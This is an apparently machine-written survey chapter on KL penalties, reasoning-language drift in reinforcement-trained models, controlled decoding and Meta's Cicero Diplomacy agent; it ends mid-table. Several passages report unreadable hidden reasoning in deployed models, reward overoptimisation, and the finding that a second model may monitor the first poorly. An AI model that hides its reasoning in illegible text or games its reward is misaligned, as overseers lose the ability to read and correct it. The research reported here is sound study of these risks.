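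Results from the full-size models give a rougher idea of how much performance models lose when they are trained to write readably. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares R1-Zero with the stages of R1's training. In the table, CNMO is a Chinese maths competition, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and Arena-Hard measures how well a model answers general requests.

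| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 53.6 |
| After training on readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 77.0 |
| After adding reward training with the language term | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 73.2 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 92.3 |

R1 matched R1-Zero on AIME but still scored lower on CNMO and GPQA. The readable style may have lowered those scores, but R1's training also took less than half the computing time of R1-Zero's and covered many tasks besides reasoning. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop at the second stage to the small number of readable examples.

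The repair was also incomplete, because R1 can still reason in English when someone asks a question in a language other than English or Chinese. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero did, and DeepSeek's researchers warn that this could make users trust it too much, since the lifelike style mostly reflects choices the researchers made when preparing the examples.

The last stage of R1's training used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, and overoptimisation appeared again. During long training on the helpfulness reward, the score kept rising while results in programming contests fell. The researchers therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

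### Why DAPO dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, removes the KL penalty. It argues that the penalty suits training on human preferences, where the aim is to adjust a model's behaviour without moving far from the original, but is unnecessary when a model is learning to reason at length, because the model "can diverge significantly from the initial model".

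That is a good reason to expect a KL penalty to hurt performance, but it doesn't show that the movement is harmless. DAPO brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for plain GRPO and 47% for DeepSeek's method on the same model. The paper breaks the 20-point gain over GRPO down into five changes, but removing the KL term isn't one of them, so the results don't show what effect removing it had.

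DAPO deals with bad text more directly. The researchers noticed that overlong replies often contained gibberish and repeated words. GRPO averages the loss within each reply before averaging across replies, so a token in a 10,000-token reply counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token reply. GRPO therefore did little to correct long stretches of gibberish. DAPO gives every token in a batch equal weight, which raised the score by only one point but made training more stable. It also penalises replies that approach the length limit.

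The algorithm still limits individual updates through clipping. Once a token's probability has risen 28% since the program sampled the replies, a good reply can't raise it further until the next round of sampling. Similarly, a bad reply can't lower a token's probability further once it has fallen 20%. These limits reset each round, so they don't cap the total distance from the original model.

### Keeping the penalty but moving the reference

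Researchers at NVIDIA kept the KL penalty in their work on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic and following instructions. It argues that the case for dropping the penalty mostly applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text. NVIDIA's starting model could already write coherent reasoning, so staying close to the reference was worthwhile.

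They set β to 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's value. Even so, the KL term could come to dominate the loss as the policy moved away from the reference, and the model then hardly learned. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the researchers replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser, clearing its running averages of past updates. One such reset restored programming scores after a sharp fall.

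By the end, the model's average scores had risen by 14.7 percentage points in maths, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains came from the whole training method, which included DAPO's clipping and its way of choosing problems, so they don't show how much the KL penalty contributed.

The KL penalty also didn't prevent one kind of degenerate text. In the third of the eight training runs, replies suddenly grew longer because the model was repeating its answers without stopping. The researchers fixed this by deducting reward from replies that didn't end properly.

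### Evidence from 2026

Some recent experiments support dropping the penalty. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on maths problems. Training was stable without a KL term. After 500 steps, a Llama model's score on the MATH-500 test equalled its best, 51.5%, and a Qwen model's final and best scores were both about 67%. When they added a penalty, smaller values of β gave better and steadier scores. This penalty differed slightly from the usual one because its reference was a sharpened version of the original model, which favours its most probable replies more strongly.

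They also tried rewarding models only for writing replies that the original model considered probable. The Qwen model's score reached 63.5% and then fell to 19.6%. Each extra token lowers a reply's probability, so this reward favours very short replies. Keeping text probable under the original model is therefore not enough to keep it useful.

In contrast, Ma and colleagues found that the same Llama model's reward collapsed when they trained it without a constraint. One of their rewards came from compiling and testing code, so a reward that is hard to exploit doesn't guarantee stable training. The KL divergence jumped during the collapse, but it also kept growing in the stable runs where the reference model corrected faulty replies, so a large KL divergence is a poor sign of collapse by itself.

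In the ARMOR experiments, a KL penalty either delayed the fall in AIME scores or nearly stopped learning. Huang and colleagues also found that raising the penalty coefficient β reduced the reverse KL much more than the forward KL.

Forward KL can keep rising after reverse KL has nearly levelled off. Suppose the reference solves a type of problem by algebra half the time and by drawing a diagram the other half. If the policy draws a diagram once in 100 attempts, the reverse KL is 0.64 nats and the forward KL is 1.61. If it draws one only once in 10,000 attempts, the reverse KL barely changes, at 0.69, but the forward KL rises to 3.91. A penalty on reverse KL therefore has little effect on a method that is already disappearing. Huang and colleagues saw the same delay or stagnation with a KL estimator whose gradient is correct, so a flaw in GRPO's usual estimator doesn't explain it.

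They used the best version of the policy so far as the reference, because penalising distance from the original model made performance deteriorate rapidly.

Besides adding a correct reply from the reference to every group, ARMOR trains a mixture of the policy and the reference:

mixture = α × policy + (1 − α) × reference

Training the mixture loosens the clipping limit for tokens that the reference favours, so the model can recover a nearly lost step faster. Suppose α is 0.8, and a useful step has a probability of 0.01 under the policy and 0.2 under the reference. In one round, a good reply could raise the policy's probability to at most 0.0128 under DAPO's limit, but to 0.0268 under ARMOR's.

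The added replies alone stopped the fall in scores but brought little further improvement. The mixture alone raised the peak score, but the model eventually collapsed. Using both raised one model's AIME 2024 score from 37.1% to 43.0% and another's from 37.0% to 48.1%. The researchers picked the best versions using AIME 2024, which inflates those scores, but scores on AIME 2025 also rose, by 2.9 and 6.4 points. Here too, replacing the reference every 80 to 160 steps worked better than keeping it fixed.

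All of these 2026 experiments judged models mainly by reward or accuracy, so a model could score well even as its reasoning became unreadable.

### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller studied the language itself. They define drift as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of D( H(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

where H is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write and π is the model's. This is a forward KL, the direction that Huang and colleagues found hard to reduce with a penalty. (Their reference was a trained model, though, and H is a theoretical distribution that nobody can calculate.)

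The theorems assume that H gives every possible text a nonzero probability. Let R(π) be the average probability that the model gives the correct answer.

**Theorem 1.** Among training runs in which R never falls, drift has no upper limit:

sup LD(π) = ∞

The proof uses a policy that always writes the least human-like reasoning possible and then the correct answer. Mixing more of this policy into the starting model never lowers R, because its answers are always correct. When this policy makes up 999 parts in 1,000 of the mixture, nearly every other text has a thousandth of its original probability, so drift has grown by about ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Each further tenfold reduction in those probabilities adds 2.3 nats.

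**Theorem 2.** For supervised training runs in which the fit to the data never gets worse, there is a finite number γ such that

LD(π) ≤ γ

The theorem assumes that the data distribution, like H, gives every possible text a nonzero probability. The bound γ depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability under H and its probability under the data distribution. If a text is a million times more likely to come from people than from the dataset, γ can be correspondingly large.

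**Theorem 3.** For every cap ε on drift, there is a looser cap δ that allows a higher reward:

max R(π) with LD(π) ≤ δ is greater than max R(π) with LD(π) ≤ ε

The optimal policy gives the correct answer with probability 1. Its drift is infinite because people sometimes give wrong answers, to which it assigns probability 0. Mixing a little of the optimal policy into the best policy within the cap ε raises the reward, so the mixture must lie outside the cap.

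### Does higher accuracy require unreadable reasoning?

Sullivan and Koller conclude from the third theorem that developers must accept more and more language drift to keep improving the most capable models with this kind of training. But the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the final answer.

Suppose people reason soundly about a problem but write down the wrong final number one time in ten. A model writes exactly the same reasoning but gets the final number wrong less often. The table shows the KL divergence between the model and people in each direction.

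| Model's accuracy | Forward KL (drift) | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, the same as people | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 nats | 0.07 nats |
| 99.99% | 0.60 nats | 0.10 nats |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 nats | 0.11 nats |
| 100% | infinite | 0.11 nats |

Measured drift becomes infinite even though every word of the reasoning is the same. The drift stays small until accuracy is almost perfect, so we can learn little from the theorem about the scores that matter in practice.

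Sullivan and Koller reply that words lose their usual meaning when faulty human working leads to a correct answer. This doesn't cover sound reasoning that ends in a slip, or a model that writes only correct human solutions. If people solve a problem once in 1,000 attempts, that model would give every successful solution 1,000 times its human probability and never write the others. Its drift, measured by forward KL, is infinite because it has dropped the failures, but its reverse KL is only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. It gets every problem right, and its words keep their ordinary meanings. The third theorem therefore depends on measuring drift with the forward KL. A large enough cap on the reverse KL wouldn't reduce accuracy.

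Training may never find such a model, because it has to come across the rare successful solutions before it can reinforce them, and it may find an unreadable route to the answer first. Experiments would have to show how much accuracy a model must give up to stay readable, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they ran none on this theorem. They cite DeepSeek's language reward as consistent with the theorem, but that reward hardly affected maths scores.

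### Guessing the answer from half the reasoning

Sullivan and Koller tested a different idea, that language drifts when a task requires behaviour the original model doesn't have. They trained base versions of Llama (1 billion parameters), Gemma (1 billion) and Qwen (1.5 billion) on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. They trained each model five times with DAPO and five times by supervised learning on worked solutions, using different random seeds.

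To measure legibility, they cut each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the very beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models read each fragment, without the question, and guessed the final answer. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. If the reasoning is easy to follow, readers should be able to guess the final answer from a fragment.

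Each legibility figure in the table is the area under a curve that plots the legibility of the reward-trained model minus that of the supervised model at each cut. A negative figure means readers found the reward-trained model harder to follow.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, counting first or last answer | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
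| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility difference at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility difference for readers trained the same way | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

Before training, the models answered the question and then went on to invent and answer new ones. The reward counted only the last answer, so a model could lose credit for a problem it had solved. Qwen already solved 61% of the problems if either its first or last answer counted, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Sullivan and Koller argue that training mainly brought out behaviour Qwen already had, while Llama and Gemma had to discover new behaviour, and their language drifted in the process. They suspect that Gemma drifted less than Llama because it rarely got an answer right and so had little reward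 to learn from.

In the last row, the readers were other copies of the same model, trained by the same method with different seeds. Reward-trained Llama and Gemma models were worse at following each other's reasoning than supervised models were, which suggests that each run changed the model's reasoning in a different way. If so, a second model trained on the same problems may be a poor monitor of the first.

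The drift was mild. One Llama model wrote that Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron, "which is 2 - 25 = 23", reaching the right answer with a wrong equation. In a problem about dog grooming, it called the $100 grooming fee "the total cost of the dog".

The results fit the explanation, but three models and one dataset are weak evidence for it. Qwen differs from the others in more than its starting accuracy. The supervised models learned from human-written solutions, so some of the gap may come from that training making them easier to read, rather than from how far reward training moved the others. The score also depends on where the decisive calculation comes, because a fragment that ends before it gives readers too little information. Because DAPO has no KL term, the experiment doesn't test whether a penalty would have kept Llama and Gemma easier to read.

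### Illegible reasoning in deployed models

Larger models have produced much stranger text. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 and found reasoning that included the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by an announcement of the final code steps. Sullivan and Koller reproduce this sample and cite a 2026 study by Panfilov and colleagues that found similarly unreadable text in the hidden reasoning of other leading models.

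Users directly see a milder form of drift. People have built translators for "Claudish", their name for the style of Anthropic's Claude models. One turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." Other people instruct models to write in Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English for technical manuals.

According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose (2025) found that leading reasoning models sometimes wrote nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning, and that removing those passages made performance considerably worse. This suggests that the models can use text that people can't read. Another 2026 study supports this: Zhu and colleagues prompted models to compress text until people could no longer read it, and models could still use it with little loss.

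But removing a passage removes calculation as well as meaning, because a model does some calculation for every token it reads or writes before the answer. Replacing the strange passages with other text of the same length would help separate the two effects. Sullivan and Koller did a similar check on their own small models, swapping in reasoning of about the same length from a different problem. The probability of the model's original answer fell significantly for all three models, under both reward training and supervised training. So, at least for those models, the content of the reasoning mattered as well as its length.

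## Scoring a frozen model's words as it writes: controlled decoding

Controlled decoding keeps the language model frozen. A second network, the *prefix scorer*, reads the unfinished reply and predicts the reward that the finished reply will get. The program uses these predictions to favour the frozen model's words that lead to higher predicted rewards. The scorer acts at every token or every few tokens, unlike a planner that acts once per message.

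In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), Mudgal, Lee and colleagues connected this method to the KL penalty and compared it with reward training. Although the model's weights never change, giving the scorer a lot of influence can make the program choose words that the model would almost never use.

### Earlier ways to steer a frozen model

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered GPT-2 with small classifiers for topic or sentiment. Before drawing each token, their program, PPLM, adjusted GPT-2's internal activations three to ten times to raise the classifier's rating. They warn that this alone soon produces unrealistic text that the classifier still rates highly, so they added a KL term and mixed the new word probabilities with the original ones. Steering raised the share of passages with the right sentiment from 19% to 40%, but fluency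 ratings still fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Picking the best of several steered passages raised the share to 74% and the fluency rating to 3.29.

PPLM was also slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, measured it at 3.1 seconds per token with the largest GPT-2, compared with 0.06 seconds without steering. GeDi took 0.095 seconds. It runs a smaller language model twice, once conditioned on the wanted label and once on the unwanted one, and rates every word in the vocabulary by comparing its two probabilities.

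*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trained a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text would have the desired attribute. In a poetry test, the tenth syllable of a line had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, FUDGE wrote "pretty", so that "clear" fell on the tenth. A simpler method, which raised the probability of words on a given topic, often repeated those words. People rated its fluency at 2.50, compared with 4.21 for FUDGE. FUDGE scores only the frozen model's 200 most probable next tokens, and it produced 420 passages in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

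### From a whole reply to the next token

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each whole reply by exp(r/β), as the section on OpenAI's preference training derived. A program that writes one token at a time needs the same rule for single tokens. The new probability of a token z after the text x is the total for all replies that continue with z:

π*(z | x) ∝ ρ(z | x) × average of exp( r(y)/β )

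The average runs over the ways the frozen model might finish the reply y after z. It depends only on the text up to z, so we can write it as exp(V/β), where V is the *value* of that text:

V(x, z) = β ln( average of exp( r(y)/β ) )

π*(z | x) = ρ(z | x) exp( V(x, z)/β ) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If the scorer computed V perfectly, choosing one token at a time would reproduce the best whole-reply policy exactly.

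Mudgal and colleagues use a simpler value, the average of r(y) itself. This gives the best choice for one token if the frozen model then writes the rest unaided. Because the program also guides the later tokens, the result only approximates the best whole-reply policy. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) gives another reason for the exponential form, which has the smallest KL divergence from the frozen model of all next-token distributions that reach a given average value.

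Suppose the bicycle shop's frozen model has written "Your bicycle is", and the scorer predicts the final satisfaction score for each of three possible next words.

| Next word | Frozen model | Predicted score | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| still | 60% | 0.2 | 45% | 9% | 0.01% |
| ready | 39% | 0.8 | 53% | 64% | 3% |
| glad | 1% | 1.5 | 3% | 27% | 97% |

At β = 1, the weights are 0.60 × e^0.2 = 0.73, 0.39 × e^0.8 = 0.87 and 0.01 × e^1.5 = 0.04. Dividing each by their total, 1.65, gives the probabilities in the table. The score for "glad" is too high. This does little harm at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the program nearly always writes "glad".

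### Two ways to train the scorer

Mudgal and colleagues call their first training method CD-FUDGE. The frozen model writes complete replies, a reward model scores them, and the scorer learns to predict the final score from every prefix of the reply. If the same prefix leads to replies with different scores, the prediction with the least squared error is their average. But most prefixes appear only once in the training data, so the scorer usually learns from a single score, which is a noisy estimate of that average.

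Their second method, CD-Q, uses the actual reward only at the last token. Everywhere else, the scorer learns to match its own average prediction one token later:

target(x) = Σ ρ(z | x) V(x, z)

For "Your bicycle is", the target is 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.39 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1.5, or about 0.45. The target accounts for every possible next word, not just the one that followed, and it works with replies from any source. However, each training position requires the frozen model's probabilities and the scorer's predictions for the whole vocabulary.

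CD-Q's predictions of reply length were much less noisy than CD-FUDGE's, but neither scorer was good at judging quality. Given two finished dialogue replies, an ordinary reward model picked the one people preferred 70.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for CD-Q and 62.9% for CD-FUDGE.

### Weighting tokens or choosing blocks

A program that uses the scorer to reweight every token, as in the example, has to run the scorer as well as the frozen model at each step. If the two are the same size and the scorer rates the whole vocabulary in one pass, this roughly doubles the computation. If the scorer has to read each candidate separately, the computation grows with the number of candidates. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, put it at about ten times that of ordinary generation for ten candidates per token.

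Alternatively, the frozen model samples K continuations of M tokens each. The program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward and repeats from there. Generation takes about K times as much compute as usual, the same as best-of-n with n = K, and scoring the continuations adds to this. But the user sees the first text after M tokens, without waiting for K complete replies.

Each choice among K blocks moves the policy at most ln K − (K − 1)/K nats from the frozen model, by the best-of-n formula, and these distances add up over the reply. With K = 6, a three-block reply has a limit of 2.9 nats, about the same as best-of-50, but the program generates only six replies' worth of text instead of fifty.

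### Results against PPO, DPO and best-of-n

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as both the frozen model and the starting point for the scorer. They also trained copies of it with PPO, DPO and IPO. PPO is the reward-training algorithm used to train InstructGPT. DPO trains directly on pairs of replies, raising the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, and IPO is a variant of DPO designed to overfit less. They plotted each method's results against KL divergence from the original model, up to 10 nats.

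| Task | Weighting each token | Choosing blocks with CD-Q | Blocks compared with best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer replies | Better than PPO, DPO and IPO | Better than PPO, DPO and IPO | Equal, with 6 samples instead of 50 |
| Helpful and harmless replies | Little gain over the trained models | Much better than PPO and IPO | Worse |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Not compared | Much better than IPO | Worse |

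The first task rewarded length because a program can measure it exactly, so the reward could not be a flawed proxy. Choosing blocks with CD-FUDGE did much worse on this task, probably because its predictions are noisier. For the other two tasks, a larger PaLM 2 model compared each reply with one from the frozen model. Best-of-n may have done best on these tasks because it scores finished replies with the reward model, which is easier than predicting quality from a fragment.

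The researchers also applied CD-Q to a model already trained with DPO. Choosing among 8 blocks with this model gave about the same win rate at 5 nats as choosing among 32 with the original model. At a win rate of 70%, four blocks were enough to match 32. With four samples each, however, CD-Q and best-of-n performed about equally well on helpfulness and harmlessness when applied to the DPO model.

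These curves compare methods at equal distance from the frozen model but don't account for differences in compute. Once trained, a PPO or DPO model needs only the ordinary amount of compute to write each reply, while choosing among 32 blocks takes at least 32 times as much per reply.

In return, the scorer is easier to reuse. The scorer trained for PaLM 2-XXS also worked with two other PaLM 2 models without retraining, and matched best-of-n. Developers can also combine scorers while the model writes. Optimising for helpfulness and harmlessness made replies longer, and adding a negative weight on length corrected this but lowered the win rate. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proposes using a safety constraint to set the balance between a reward and a cost, instead of tuning it by hand.

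### Why blocks stay fluent

The frozen model writes every block as a continuation of the text so far, and choosing among K samples can make a block at most K times as probable. If the blocks in the bicycle example were single words, four samples would include "glad" only 4% of the time, however highly the scorer rated it. Token weighting has no such limit, because a large scoring error or a small β can make exp(V/β) very large, which is how "glad" went from 1% to 97%.

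The protection is weaker with short blocks. A reply of B blocks can become up to K^B times as probable as it was under the frozen model, and shorter blocks mean a larger B. Mudgal and colleagues tested blocks of up to 32 tokens and found that shorter ones generally gave a worse win rate for the same KL divergence.

With token weighting, a program can limit the damage by considering only the words the frozen model rates most probable. This only partly works, because when the model gives one word nearly all the probability, even the second most probable word may be wrong.

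Neither method prevents fluent lies, such as "Your bicycle is ready" when nobody has repaired it.

### When the guided text is new to the scorer

A scorer trained on the frozen model's replies has few training examples that begin "Your bicycle is glad", so its predictions for what should come next are unreliable. One bad word can then lead to another. Stronger guidance makes this more likely because it moves the text further from the training data.

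Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* when summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward from three earlier methods, including FUDGE-style training, began to fall once the token-level KL divergence passed 0.4 nats. To fix this, the researchers sample four replies per prompt, train the scorer on them, use it to guide new replies and retrain it on those. At 0.8 nats, their method reached a reward of about 3.5, while the others stayed below 3.2.

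In a dialogue test, a 1-billion-parameter scorer guided an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. GPT-4 preferred the guided replies to the unguided ones 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for DPO and 64.9% for a FUDGE-style scorer. Training took half as much computation as DPO but eight times as much as the FUDGE-style scorer, and the scorer must also run whenever the model writes. In a separate test, a third round of training added little.

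### A value that allows for later guidance

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) returned to the exact value, V = β ln(average of exp(r/β)), and showed that using the average reward instead can make the program choose the wrong token. Suppose the first token leads to one of two branches. The left branch always earns a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the frozen model earns a reward of 1 with 5% probability and nothing otherwise, so its average is only 0.05.

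The average-reward rule scores the left branch higher. But if the program went right, it could guide the next choice as well and almost always earn the full point. At β = 0.1, the exact value of the right branch is 0.70. If the frozen model chooses the branches equally often, the program earns about 0.44 points with the average-reward rule. Lowering β to 0.01 reduces this to about 0.11, because the program then goes left almost every time. With the exact value, the program earns nearly 1 point at either β.

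When an answer is simply right or wrong, the scorer only has to predict p, the frozen model's chance of finishing correctly. The exact value is then

V = β ln( 1 − p + p e^(1/β) )

so one scorer works for any β. To train it, Zhou and colleagues let the guided model write the opening and the frozen model finish the reply. The scorer therefore learns from the openings it will meet in use, and p keeps its correct meaning.

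A 1-billion-parameter scorer guided two 8-billion-parameter Llama models on school maths problems (GSM8K) and competition maths problems (MATH). The average-reward columns show results for the method of Mudgal and colleagues.

| Frozen model and test | Accuracy unguided | Accuracy with average reward | Accuracy with exact value | KL with average reward | KL with exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
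| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.7 |

Q♯ was only slightly more accurate than the older average-reward method, but it stayed much closer to the frozen model. With strong guidance, the average-reward method moved so far from the frozen model that its accuracy fell below the unguided level. A scorer of the same size also raised the MATH accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter scorer raised it to 64.1%, so the scorer can be far smaller than the model it guides.

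Guidance can also fix faults that reward training does not. In a path-finding puzzle, a model had learned to guess the first step and then follow that path to its end. Two methods that change the weights, REINFORCE and a variant of DPO, did no better than guessing, and DPO itself fell to zero accuracy. Both kinds of value guidance were almost perfectly accurate.

### Guiding only the uncertain words

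Hu and colleagues found that a scorer trained FUDGE-style often gives nearly the same value to every token after the first few, because each prefix of a reply has the same target. Their alternative requires only that the average prediction over a reply match the reply's final score. When they inserted "Banana elephant purple." halfway through replies, the new scorer for a small Qwen3 model rated those words 4.8 standard deviations below the rest, compared with 1.3 for the FUDGE-style scorer. But the new scorer's individual predictions no longer have to equal expected rewards, so the derivation of exp(V/β) doesn't strictly apply to them.

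They also guided the frozen model only where it was uncertain, with its probability spread over several possible next tokens. They tested Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Scores usually peaked when they guided 20% to 80% of tokens, and guiding more sometimes made the replies worse. In most settings, guiding about 20% matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. They scored most of these tests with a reward model from the same family as the one used in training, but a smaller check with GPT-4o showed similar trends.

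With 20% to 40% of tokens guided, Qwen3 models that had only learned to predict text matched Alibaba's chat-trained versions on most tests. Llama 3 models matched their chat-trained versions on harmlessness but not on helpfulness or honesty. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the original Llama models' poor fluency, which a scorer can't repair if none of the candidate words is good.

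## Cicero: a planner for Diplomacy that speaks through a language model

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres. Every turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then reveal their orders at the same time. Two equally supported units block each other, so players need help from rivals to advance, but promises are not binding.

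In 2022, Meta's Cicero became the first AI agent to match strong human players at the full game of Diplomacy, including the conversation between players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero joins a planner trained partly on reward to a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. The planner sends the language model a list of moves that a person can read, rather than a learned code like the one the planners used in the bargaining game.

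### From a plan to a message

At the start of each turn, a model trained on human games uses the board and Cicero's conversations to estimate what every player will do. There are far too many possible combinations of orders to compare, so Cicero keeps 35 likely ones for each player.

The planner then adjusts these predictions on the assumption that players tend to choose moves that help them. It does this for Cicero and one other player at a time, because the other five can't see the messages between those two. Finally, it combines the predictions and picks the orders that should work best for Cicero.

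Those orders become half of the *intent*, the plan that the language model has to express. The other half is a set of orders for the player Cicero is writing to. Cicero picks the set that helps it most from those that this player might accept and that people would plausibly discuss. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with the other player's support, the message might be "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

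Filters then discard bad messages. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays its latest plan when time runs out.

The language model had to learn how messages relate to plans, but the 12.9 million human messages in its training data were not labelled with plans. The orders that players eventually gave were a poor substitute, because people lie and change their minds. The researchers instead trained another model to infer the plan from the conversation. They first removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, judged by how well a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would fit afterwards. When labelling a message, they added a line to the conversation in which each player confirmed the orders. On a small hand-labelled test, the inferred plans contained the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

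Experts rated unfiltered messages written for 126 game situations. When the language model was given only the conversation, 76% of its messages were consistent with Cicero's plan. Adding the board raised this to 83%, and adding the intent raised it to 93%.

### Which parts learned from reward

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) lists every model in Cicero. Only two of the models it uses in play learned from reward, and neither reads or writes messages.

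| Part | Its job | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Value model | Estimates each player's final score from the board | Reward in self-play |
| Move policy | Suggests strong moves and guesses how other players will coordinate | Reward in self-play, held near human play |
| Move predictor | Predicts orders from the board and conversation | Human games |
| Message writer | Turns an intent into a message | Internet text, then human games |
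| Nonsense filters | Reject faulty messages | Human messages and deliberately spoiled ones |
| Message scheduler | Decides whether to write to a player | Human games, plus hand-written rules |

Reward updates therefore could not damage Cicero's English. However, the language model could still receive an intent unlike those it had trained on, a weakness shared by the learned codes in the bargaining agents. This sometimes happened when Cicero planned an attack, because people seldom announce an attack to the victim. The researchers considered richer intents, such as a tone of voice, but these would have made the problem worse.

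### Maximising value while staying close to human play

The planning rule, piKL, comes from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Each player's predicted policy π maximises

expected value − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

where τ, the *anchor*, is a model of what people do in that position. This is OpenAI's KL penalty applied to moves instead of text, so if the other players' choices stay fixed, the best policy has the same form as before:

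π(move) ∝ τ(move) × exp( value(move) / λ )

Suppose Italy has promised to support Austria. The anchor assigns an 80% probability to Italy keeping the promise and 20% to it attacking. Supporting Austria would earn Italy 0.15 of the game's total score on average, and attacking would earn it 0.20.

| Italy's move | Anchor | Value | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support Austria | 80% | 0.15 | 71% | 3% |
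| Attack Austria | 20% | 0.20 | 29% | 97% |

At λ = 0.1, the extra 0.05 multiplies the odds of an attack by e^0.5, or 1.65. At λ = 0.01, it multiplies them by e⁵, or 148.

In a real game, the value of a move depends on what everyone else does. The algorithm therefore runs many rounds, in which each player responds to the average of the others' earlier choices. Cicero ran 256 rounds for each pair of players and drew a new λ each time from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, since some people follow habit more than others. For its own final choice it used a λ of 0.003, so it could depart from human habits that were mistakes.

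Messages affect the plan by changing the anchor. Without planning, false messages would easily mislead Cicero. In one test position, the move predictor gave a 94% chance that England would send an army to Norway. When Russia thanked England for agreeing to send it to Belgium, although England had agreed to nothing, the predictor gave Belgium an 85% chance. In human games, people usually send such thanks after a real agreement. Planning corrects the error by checking whether the move would be good for England.

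Anchored planning can also predict people better than imitation alone, which poorly captures how strong players think ahead. In chess, Jacob and colleagues added a related search method to a model that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999. This raised the share of those players' moves it predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3%.

### Why self-play fails with human partners

An agent that learns chess by playing itself needs no human examples. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an ideal strategy doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. There is no such guarantee in Diplomacy, because a player's success depends on allies with their own expectations.

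*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) shows the difference with DORA, an agent that learned a version of the game without messages entirely through self-play. In a two-player variant, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, where an equal share would be 14.3%, one DORA scored 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an older agent built on human games. One SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs.

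DORA had learned conventions that worked only with copies of itself. A support order must match the supported move exactly, so allies must agree on who attacks, who supports and where. Many arrangements work equally well, and self-play settles on one arbitrarily. Even two DORAs from separate training runs couldn't cooperate, and each scored between 3% and 8% in a game with six copies of the other. The negotiation agents of 2017 drifted from English for much the same reason when both copies learned together.

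In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) kept self-play but used piKL to choose moves, with a fixed human anchor throughout training. They entered two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. They also entered a third agent, BRBot, which had learned to play against imitations of people. Each agent played 50 games, always as the only agent among six people.

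| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger anchor | 27% | 1 |
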